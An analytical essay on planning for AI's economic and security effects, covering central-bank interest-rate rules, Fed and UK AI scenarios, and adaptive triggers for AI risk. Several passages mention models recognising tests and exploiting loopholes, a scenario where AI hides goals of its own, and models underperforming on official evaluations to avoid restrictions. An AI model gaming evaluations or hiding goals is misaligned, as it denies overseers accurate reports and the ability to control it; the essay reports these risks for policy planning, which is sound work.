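In May 2026 Swati Dhingra, another member of the Bank's committee, told MPs that she did not know how to put probabilities on its scenarios, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But she still used them to reason about policy. She thought interest rates were already high enough to control inflation in something like scenario B, and that a more severe scenario would mean a worse trade-off between inflation and output.

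Taylor would prefer some guidance on probabilities, and Dhar uses them routinely for investors. Dhar gives each scenario its own average and spread, and then combines them:

total variance = average of the scenarios' variances + variance of their averages

Suppose, with invented odds, that an ordinary scenario has a 90 per cent chance and an AI boom has a 10 per cent chance. Growth averages 2 per cent in the ordinary scenario, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 7 per cent in the boom, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined average is 2.5 per cent. The combined variance is 3.55 (1.3 within the scenarios plus 2.25 between them), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A bell-shaped fan with that average and spread would show a 24 per cent chance of growth between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent. The mixture of the two scenarios gives only 8 per cent, because most ordinary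 outcomes fall below that range and most booms fall above it. Attaching probabilities to scenarios therefore adds information, but only if somebody can defend the 10 per cent.

When nobody can, a forecaster can publish the probability at which a decision changes. Suppose a standby retraining system wastes £1 billion if AI does little and saves £9 billion, after its own costs, if AI displaces many workers. It is worth having if the chance of displacement exceeds

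1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10 per cent

If forecasters gave a rough band, such as "between 5 and 20 per cent", ministers would know that the case is close. If the band were 20 to 50 per cent, they could go ahead without a more exact figure. The band would still be a judgement, and the forecaster should say whose it is.

Triggers further reduce the need for probabilities, because officials can wait for signs that a scenario is under way, but those signs have to appear early enough to be useful. In Taylor's nine combinations, the strength of second-round effects was hardly visible in the first year. With AI the wait could be far longer, since three of Jones and Tonetti's growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Triggers based on GDP would therefore often come too late, and wages or hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI would be better triggers.

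The remaining complaint is that nobody can score a scenario that carries no probability. But a scenario makes a conditional claim, and a forecaster can check that claim later by putting what actually happened into the original model:

total error = error from wrong assumptions + error from the model

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) re-examined the August 2021 forecast, which had badly underestimated inflation in late 2022. According to Taylor's summary, much of the error disappears when the model uses the actual paths of energy prices and global export prices. That part of the error came from failing to predict a war, rather than from misunderstanding how energy prices affect inflation.

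An AI scenario could face the same test. If forecasters assumed that firms would hand a fifth of office work to AI by 2030 and the actual share was a tenth, they could rerun their model with a tenth and compare the result with actual productivity. Productivity is noisy, so one comparison would provide little evidence, but comparisons across industries would provide more. The test is impossible if forecasters describe the technology only as "rapid progress" without saying how to measure it.

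### A checklist for AI scenarios

Before publishing an AI scenario, a fiscal authority or central bank should be able to answer yes to these questions.

1. Does it name the decision it is meant to inform, and the date by which somebody must make that decision?
2. Does it describe AI's progress in terms that outsiders can measure, such as the share of work that firms hand over or the cost of a task?
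3. Do employment, wages, profits, interest rates and tax receipts move together in a way the authors can explain?
4. Across the whole set, do the authors vary the step from AI's abilities to economic growth, and at least one assumption that their own staff all share?
5. Does it include the policy response, with a realistic delay before officials recognise what is happening?
6. Can a reader tell which path is the official baseline, and how extreme the others are meant to be?
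7. If there are no probabilities, do the authors give the probability at which the decision would change?
8. Does it list early signs, with numbers, and say what officials would do on seeing them?
9. Have the authors saved the model and its assumptions, and set a date for comparing them with what happened?

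## What should a central bank do if AI may be changing the economy's capacity?

A central bank can publish several AI scenarios, but at each meeting it has to set one interest rate. Any rate it chooses, including an unchanged one, implies a view of potential output and the natural rate of interest.

The Taylor rule, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows how the rate depends on both:

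interest rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Here 2 per cent is the inflation target, and the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds potential. American inflation was 3.7 per cent in late August, according to *In Our Time*, a speech by the Federal Reserve's chairman (Warsh, 2026). If the natural rate is 1 per cent and output equals potential, the rule gives an interest rate of 5.55 per cent. The Fed's rate in November was between 3.75 and 4 per cent.

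The rule gives the midpoint of that range only if the economy could produce nearly 3.4 per cent more than it does, or if the natural rate is about −0.7 per cent. For comparison, CBO expects AI to add 1 per cent to output by 2036. Few central bankers follow the rule exactly, and some may expect inflation to fall on its own as energy prices settle. But a committee that keeps its rate well below 5.55 per cent needs a reason like one of these.

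### Demand first, supply later

AI can lower inflation by letting firms produce more with the same workers and machines. The cost of each unit falls, competition pushes firms to pass some of the saving on to customers, and the central bank can set a lower interest rate than it otherwise would.

AI also raises demand, and it can do so years before it raises supply. Companies have to build data centres before they can use them, and households may spend more now because they expect higher incomes or because their shares have gone up. Warsh estimated that AI accounted for more than half of this year's growth in business investment. The building boom has raised demand for chips, electricity and copper, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November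 that the build-out was pushing inflation up and that productivity gains might push it down only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

Whether AI first lowers or raises inflation depends largely on expectations. In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements modelled the same rise in productivity under two assumptions. Inflation fell at first when households and firms did not foresee the gains, but rose when they did, because they spent more straight away. Today's share prices suggest that many investors do expect large gains.

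AI's effect on the natural rate depends on how long the gains last, as the president of the St. Louis Fed explained in a speech in May (Musalem 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*). In the standard model, the natural rate rises and falls with expected growth. The table assumes they move one for one.

| What AI does to productivity | Expected growth next year | Natural rate |
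|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% this year, but half the gain fades next year | 0.5 pp lower | 0.5 pp lower |
| Raises it by 1% this year, permanently | unchanged | unchanged |
| Raises its growth by 1 pp this year, and half the extra growth continues next year | 0.5 pp higher | 0.5 pp higher |

Real interest rates would therefore need to be highest under the most optimistic view of AI, in which growth stays high. Jefferson also said that permanently faster productivity growth would require higher real rates, because firms would invest and borrow more.

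The natural rate could also rise and then fall. Fed governor Lisa Cook thinks it may be higher now than before the pandemic because of AI investment. She said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook 2026) that the increase could reverse once the gains arrive, or if well-off people, who tend to save more, receive a larger share of income.

Cook also warned that unemployment may become a poor guide to spare capacity. Suppose AI displaces workers and unemployment rises from 4 to 6 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, each extra point of unemployment means output is 2 per cent further below potential, so a central bank following the Taylor rule would cut its interest rate by 2 points. But if the displaced workers lack the skills for the jobs on offer, the economy has no spare capacity and the cut mainly raises inflation. Cook thinks education and workforce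 policy may suit that problem better than monetary policy.

### Warsh and his colleagues

Kevin Warsh has chaired the Fed since late May, and President Trump has pressed him for lower rates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a December 2025 interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026), Warsh called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes." Before taking office, he argued that AI would allow lower rates because a more efficient economy can grow faster without more inflation.

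The Fed has not cut rates on that basis under his leadership. It held them at his first meeting in June, when he set up a task force on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). In September, with the Iran war adding to inflation, it raised them for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Investors expect another quarter-point rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

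Warsh's statements have become more guarded. In August he said the task force's recommendations would not affect current decisions and that the Fed should focus on prices. In October he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation, Almazora (2026) reports in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*. On 16 November he said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up the discovery of ideas, but he did not mention inflation, which many of his colleagues blame partly on data centres. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls his argument a long-run bet.

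Musalem made the fullest case against acting on that bet now. He describes AI as a "news shock", a promise of future supply that raises demand today. If the Fed tolerates the resulting inflation, people may stop expecting it to return to target, and it could then stay high whether or not the productivity gains arrive. If the Fed instead keeps rates high enough to restrain demand, it can cut them later if the gains arrive. This argument is stronger than it would have been in 2019 because, by Warsh's count in August, inflation had been too high for 65 months.

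Musalem is less convincing about how much evidence he needs. In early 2026 his staff put the chance that American productivity had entered a high-growth period at 25 per cent, and he wants stronger evidence than that before changing policy. But a central bank that acts on its best estimate should already give the high-growth case a quarter of the weight. If growth in that case were 1 percentage point faster, the best estimate of trend growth would be a quarter of a point above the low-growth figure. That could justify a slightly different interest rate, which might be higher because faster trend growth can raise the natural rate.

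Some economists argue that low rates would speed up the arrival of new technology by making research and investment cheaper. Musalem replies that this argument requires faith in both the technology and the Fed's power to influence investment in it. Companies that expect enormous returns from AI will probably not cancel a data centre because rates rose by a quarter of a point. This also weakens the case for raising rates to restrain the boom, because higher rates may mostly hurt other borrowers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, expects "Main Street" to pay for a boom that the Fed can't cool, and Warsh acknowledged in August that housing and farming were already under strain.

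### The Fed's AI scenarios

According to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), Warsh used his November speech to describe three scenarios that Fed staff are studying, which he called illustrative and not forecasts. The last column below applies the reasoning above to each scenario and is not the Fed's.

| Scenario | Growth | Employment | Likely direction of interest rates |
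|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners of capital share the gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Near full employment | Higher in real terms, because the natural rate rises |
| AI displaces many workers | Above its long-run average | Unemployment too high for full employment | Unclear, because some of the unemployment is not spare capacity |
| Returns on AI investment disappoint | Slowdown after share prices fall | A more notable rise in unemployment | Lower, because demand falls |

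Rates would probably fall furthest if AI disappointed. A politician who wants AI to succeed and interest rates to fall may have to choose.

In February, Fed governor Michael Barr compared scenarios for AI adoption in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He favoured one with gradual adoption, according to a summary by the research firm Continuum Economics. He also considered one in which rapid adoption causes large-scale job losses.

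### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

People who want the Fed to trust in AI often cite Alan Greenspan's decisions as chairman during the computer boom. By September 1996 unemployment had fallen to a little over 5 per cent. Fed staff thought inflation would rise if unemployment stayed below about 5½ per cent, and they forecast that it would. Several members of the rate-setting committee wanted to raise rates.

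Greenspan argued that the official productivity figures had to be wrong. Wages were growing and profits were strong, yet inflation was not rising, which made little sense if productivity was barely growing. A breakdown by industry, which he had asked staff to produce, showed productivity falling for years in many service industries, and he found that hard to believe. He also thought that workers who feared losing their jobs were asking for smaller pay rises. The committee left its interest rate at 5.25 per cent.

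The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate once, to 5.5 per cent, in March 1997 and then waited. Unemployment fell to about 4 per cent by 2000, while underlying inflation fell from around 3 per cent towards 2 per cent. Revised figures later confirmed Chairman Alan Greenspan's hunch that productivity was growing faster than the official data showed.

Greenspan argued against raising rates, which is different from arguing for cuts. As Musalem points out, the Fed's rate stayed more than 3 points above inflation for most of this period. In November 2026 the rate was about 0.2 points above the August inflation figure. The Fed did cut in 1998, but in response to a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and an American hedge fund. It reversed those cuts the next year and had raised its rate to 6.5 per cent by May 2000. Two members of the committee, Laurence Meyer and Al Broaddus,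 had stressed all along that faster productivity growth also raises the natural rate.

Greenspan was right about productivity, but he was also lucky. Musalem lists other forces that held inflation down, including smaller budget deficits, expanding world trade and a deep recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. He thinks such forces are now absent or pushing inflation up. The productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 also ended, and DeLong (2016), in *Brookings Productivity Festival*, called it "a one-time blip", although economists at the time had hoped it was permanent.

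The evidence that persuaded Greenspan is only partly present today. Profits at large American companies have grown by more than 20 per cent in a year, which is consistent with unmeasured productivity gains. But in 1996 inflation was not rising when the models implied that it should, and hidden productivity growth could explain why. In 2026 inflation is well above target, so there is no similar puzzle to explain.

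### What the Fed got wrong in the 1970s

In the 1970s the Fed made the opposite mistake. Policymakers were slow to recognise that productivity growth had slowed, so they thought the economy had more spare capacity than it did and kept interest rates too low while inflation rose.

Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, reconstructed the estimates that policymakers had in the 1970s. He found that the Taylor rule implied interest rates close to the ones the Fed set when he used those estimates, but much higher rates when he used the figures available decades later. He concluded that policymakers could have followed a sensible rule and still produced the high inflation of that decade.

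A bank that overestimates growth makes two errors, which at first pull in opposite directions. It overestimates the natural rate, which makes its interest rate too high, and it overestimates potential by a larger amount each year, which makes its interest rate too low. If it overestimates growth by 1 point a year and the natural rate moves one for one with growth, the error in the Taylor rule after n years is

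error in the interest rate = 1 − 0.5 × n

The rate is half a point too high after one year, about right after two, and 1.5 points too low after five. A central bank that wrongly believed in an AI boom might therefore not notice its mistake for the first few years.

Orphanides's account of the 1970s has critics. John Taylor doubted that serious economists at the Fed believed the official estimates of potential. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the Fed typically raised its interest rate by less than inflation rose, so the real rate fell when it should have risen. On that evidence, better estimates of potential would have helped but would not have been enough. Musalem draws on both explanations, saying the Fed overestimated potential growth and also blamed inflation on oil prices and other forces outside its control.

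### Starting from the previous rate

Warsh said in August that he wished economists understood the economy well enough to rely on something like the Taylor rule, and promised work on "more robust rules". One candidate is the difference rule, which sets the interest rate by adjusting its previous level. Orphanides and John Williams, who now heads the New York Fed, recommended such rules in 2002 after studying how a central bank should act when it does not know the natural rates of interest and unemployment. They found that ignoring this uncertainty does much more harm than overstating it.

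A simple version, for a bank that decides once a year, is

new rate = last year's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × change in the output gap

The natural rate does not appear. The bank still uses potential output, but only to judge how the output gap has changed, so an error that is the same in both years cancels out.

In the table below, inflation is 2 per cent, output equals true potential, the natural rate is 1 per cent, and last year's interest rate was the correct 3 per cent. The two inflation columns show where inflation would eventually settle if the bank never discovered its error. Inflation can settle only when output equals true potential and the real interest rate equals the true natural rate.

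| The bank's error | Taylor rule: interest rate now | Taylor rule: inflation settles at | Difference rule: interest rate now | Difference rule: inflation settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Potential 2% too high in both years | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Potential 2% too low in both years | 4% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Potential 2% too high this year only, then permanently | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
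| Potential 2% too high in both years, natural rate 1 pp too low | 1% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

Under the Taylor rule, overestimating potential by 2 per cent makes the interest rate 1 point too low and eventually adds 2 points to inflation. The difference rule avoids setting the rate too low if the error is old. If the error is new, the rate is still 1 point too low at first, as the fourth row shows, but the bank then keeps raising it for as long as inflation exceeds the target.

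Another version replaces the output gap with unemployment and needs no estimate of potential:

new rate = last year's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − change in the unemployment rate

With inflation at 3.7 per cent and unemployment steady, roughly the situation in the United States in August, the bank would raise its rate by 0.85 points over the year. Warsh and Musalem could agree on that increase even if they disagreed about AI.

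### What a difference rule gives up

A bank that follows a difference rule ignores useful information about the level of the economy. Suppose unemployment is stuck at 8 per cent, everyone agrees that 4 per cent would be sustainable, and inflation is on target. The difference rule leaves the interest rate unchanged, but the Taylor rule, using the same rule of thumb for unemployment as before, gives a rate 4 points lower than it would at full employment.

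The bank's earlier mistakes also carry over into its current rate. If last year's rate was 2 per cent instead of 3, and inflation has risen to 3 per cent as a result, the bank needs a rate of 4 per cent to restore the right real rate. Moving half a point at a time, the bank needs four decisions to get there, which take four years in the annual version. Orphanides and Williams had the bank adjust every quarter, which is much faster, but quick repeated adjustments can cause other problems. The bank keeps raising its rate until inflation is back on target, even if it has already done enough. If people expect the bank to succeed, inflation falls early and the rises stop. If they expect last year's inflation to continue, the rises can overshoot and set off growing swings in output and inflation. Andrew Levin and John Williams found in 2003 that difference rules that worked well in models where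 people expect the bank to succeed could work very badly in models where people expect past inflation to continue.

AI could also change the economy too fast for old errors to cancel out. If it displaced enough workers in one year to raise unemployment by 2 points without creating any spare capacity, the unemployment version would wrongly cut the rate by 2 points. If potential output suddenly grew 5 points faster, actual output kept pace and the bank didn't notice the change in potential, the output version would treat the extra growth as overheating and raise the rate by 2.5 points. Because the natural rate would have risen too, that increase would be partly right, but only by accident.

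A central bank could calculate both rules at every meeting without being bound by either, and publish the results with the estimates of potential output and the natural rate behind its decision. When the rules agree, its view of AI makes little difference to the interest rate it sets. If the Taylor rule gives a much lower rate only because the bank has raised its estimate of potential output, the case for a cut depends on its view of AI. The committee could then ask for the kind of evidence Greenspan had, such as inflation that stays low when it ought to be rising, before acting on that estimate.

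## How should AI policy bodies plan without a baseline?

A central bank that misjudges AI can usually correct its interest rate later, but AI policy bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute may not be able to correct their mistakes. These bodies also have less information to plan with, because AI has no equivalent of GDP and no law requires anyone to publish a baseline for it.

### No GDP for AI

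The nearest thing to an official series is the record of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as scores approach 100 per cent, and developers may train models on the questions without disclosing it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that models also often do worse in real use than in tests. It adds that models now more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. This makes benchmark scores different from GDP, which is noisy but doesn't change because statisticians are measuring it.

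Mistakes can also be harder to reverse. A government that was wrong about growth can change taxes at the next budget, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies that others make.

Policy also affects the technology itself. In 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at first, so that officials could assess it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. If such a restriction prevents an attack, a forecast of the attack will look wrong. Central banks have a similar problem with inflation forecasts, but they have decades of data on how interest rates affect prices.

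### Planning as if AI stood still

A budget office that assumes AI has no effect still extends past productivity growth. An AI policy body that assumes no change plans as though AI's abilities will stay where they are, which is a much stronger assumption. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a way to test that assumption against a survey in which people forecast benchmark scores for 2025.

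| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error if nothing had changed | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 points | 0.7 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 points | 12.6 points |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. Even from that starting point, an assumption of no change would have been wrong by about 17 points. On a third test, which measured hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low.

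Forecasts several years ahead have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of about 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In a separate study, most biosecurity experts thought AI would not cross a critical threshold until 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025.

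Mathematics provides a more recent example. Bengio and colleagues cited experts who saw an even chance of AI scoring 55 per cent on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These examples probably exaggerate the bias. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too slow before then, but it can't yet be proved too fast. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because its questions had fixed dates. One-year forecasts also deserve more trust than longer ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the 2025 forecasts about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue.

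Extending a trend is safer than assuming no change, but the trend can speed up. METR, an American evaluation group, measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that AI completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that this time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It also says such abilities double about every seven months. At that rate the figure would have reached only about 39 minutes, but a rise to 12 hours implies a doubling about every three months. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, gave a figure of just over two hours because their evidence stopped before December 2025. Software tasks suit AI unusually well, so none of these figures applies to work in general.

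### Britain's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, produced the new scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department and published them in June 2026. They describe 2030 and leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. CBO's baseline similarly assumes current law.

The method dates from 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new edition, it rewrote all the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, which raised the number of uncertainties to six. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a higher security score means safer AI.

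| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and AI adds little to growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread and so does misuse | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and wages rise | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
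| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides goals of its own | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office gives no probabilities and says estimating them is outside the project's scope. It does rule out a standstill, since even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. It renamed the least dramatic 2023 scenario, "AI Disappoints", because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities, and merged an older scenario about unpredictable AI into Take-Off.

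AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but the economic results differ. In the first, the British economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year, roughly double the OBR's estimate of potential growth. In the second, growth falls because people who lose their jobs spend less and much of the profit goes to foreign companies. A finance ministry could therefore forecast AI's capabilities correctly and still get the direction of British growth wrong.

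The office also expects AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth, but doesn't say when. In the OBR's forecast for 2031, AI contributes about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.1% growth in output per hour. A department that uses both documents needs to know that they differ on how much AI contributes to productivity growth.

Important assumptions move together across these scenarios, a weakness Alan Taylor also found in the Bank of England's scenarios. The highest capability score appears only with the lowest security score. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because nobody controlled it. A sixth scenario with very capable, well-controlled AI would help separate the two causes.

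The health department has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that advanced AI would arrive, kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI, and extended them further into the future. Its staff then compared the effects on patients, workers and the care system, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. This probably made the exercise more useful for planning hospital services. But the department dropped both slow scenarios, so it could not examine what would happen if it reorganised hospitals around AI that turned out to be less capable than expected.

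### Acting before the evidence is in

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four trajectories, varying only the pace of AI progress. It is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official view. Bengio and colleagues include all four trajectories in their report and call each of them plausible.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison | Nearest British scenarios |
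|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | None |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do a month's professional work | Computing power on chips | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
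| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 | Take-Off |

The first trajectory assumes that progress reaches fundamental limits soon after 2025, which did not happen in 2026. Progress could still stall in 2027 or later, but AI would by then be far more capable than the trajectory describes.

Governments will have to choose policies before they know how AI will develop. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In July, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies,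 but they consider contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

More frequent evidence helps a little. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun publishing updates between annual reports because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. But the dilemma is less severe if a government can split the decision, paying for preparations now and deciding later whether to use them.

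### Finding where a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for choices like these. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and simulate it again. RAND researchers used the method on a southern California water agency's long-term plan and found that the plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported supplies, and less rain soaked into the ground.

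Suppose a government fears that AI will become able to attack a hospital or power company with little human help. Its first plan is to wait until testers find this ability in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. The developer would then restrict the model to trusted users while hospitals and power companies fix their weaknesses. The plan works if those fixes are done before somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability.

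The result depends on how long the repairs take and how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Government Office for Science puts the present lag at about three months, and in Transformation Economy it is about 18 months. The table shows how early the repairs would have to start, in months before the closed model arrives.

| Lag of open models | Repairs take 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
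|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 months | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the tests fails in the 9 of the 20 futures where the number is above zero, and the lag in all 9 is six months or less. If the government starts repairs six months earlier, the revised plan fails in only 3 futures. In those, the lag is three months or less and the repairs take at least eight months.

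The table shows which conditions lead to failure, but nine failures out of 20 do not mean a 45 per cent chance of failure, because the analyst chose the rows and columns. Officials can then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of starting early, which is a narrower question than how AI will develop. In this example, the three-month row describes the present, so the answer depends mostly on how long the repairs would take, which engineers can estimate.

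### Signposts and triggers

With a lag of three months and repairs that take a year, the government needs to start repairs nine months before closed models become dangerous. It can't schedule that start because nobody knows when they will become dangerous. Under an adaptive plan, officials instead watch an indicator, called a signpost, and carry out a prepared response when it reaches a set value, called a trigger.

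The signpost here could be the longest simulated cyberattack that the best model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose security experts consider 160 hours, about a month's work, to be dangerous. If this measure doubles at a steady rate, the trigger should be

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months of warning needed ÷ months per doubling)

With nine months of warning, the trigger is 66 hours if the measure doubles every seven months and 20 hours if it doubles every three. If officials choose 66 hours and the measure turns out to double every three months, closed models become dangerous after about four months, five months before the repairs are finished, and open models after about seven.

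Officials would also agree on the response in advance. Once the results of two independent tests exceeded 20 hours, the finance ministry would release money that the legislature had already approved for repairs, and developers would give the security staff of hospitals and power companies early access to their best models. A minister could stop this only by publishing reasons. If the lag of open models fell to one month, the government would need 11 months of warning, so the trigger would drop to about 13 hours. If progress stopped for a year, officials could pause the remaining repairs.

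The Government Office for Science encourages departments to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. But it leaves them to choose the indicators and trigger values, and a department could complete the exercise without choosing any.

### Gaming, false alarms and delay

No theory shows that 160 hours is dangerous and 150 is not, but the exact threshold matters less when progress is exponential. If the true danger level were 80 or 320 hours, the trigger would be off by one doubling, or about three months at the faster rate, and officials can add three months to the warning period to allow for this. Abrupt progress is a bigger problem. Bengio and colleagues note that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A similar jump in hacking ability could take a model past both the trigger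 and the danger level between two tests, so some protections have to be in place before any trigger is reached.

People can also game a trigger. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions could train its model to do badly on the official test, and a model that can detect the test might do badly without anyone intending it. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has withheld its whole framework for evaluating advanced models. That may make gaming harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government acts when a model reaches a threshold. Publishing the thresholds and planned responses, while keeping the questions secret, would allow that check.

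Precaution also has drawbacks. Restricting a model delays its use in medicine and research, and may keep it from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. False alarms therefore do much less harm with some responses than with others. Repairing hospital computers is useful even if AI progress stops, because human hackers already attack hospitals. A long ban on new models would do harm for little benefit if the danger never came. Governments should be willing to start repairs early but require stronger evidence before imposing a ban. Minimax regret also supports this distinction.

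Finally, scenario work can become a substitute for deciding. The British government drew up its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025, and had to replace them by June 2026. An adaptive plan can cause similar delay if ministers answer every warning by saying that AI has not yet reached the trigger. To prevent this, a plan should set a date by which officials must have chosen the indicator, secured the money and rehearsed the response. If a measure doubles every three months, models can go from 10 hours to 160 during a year spent discussing the right trigger.
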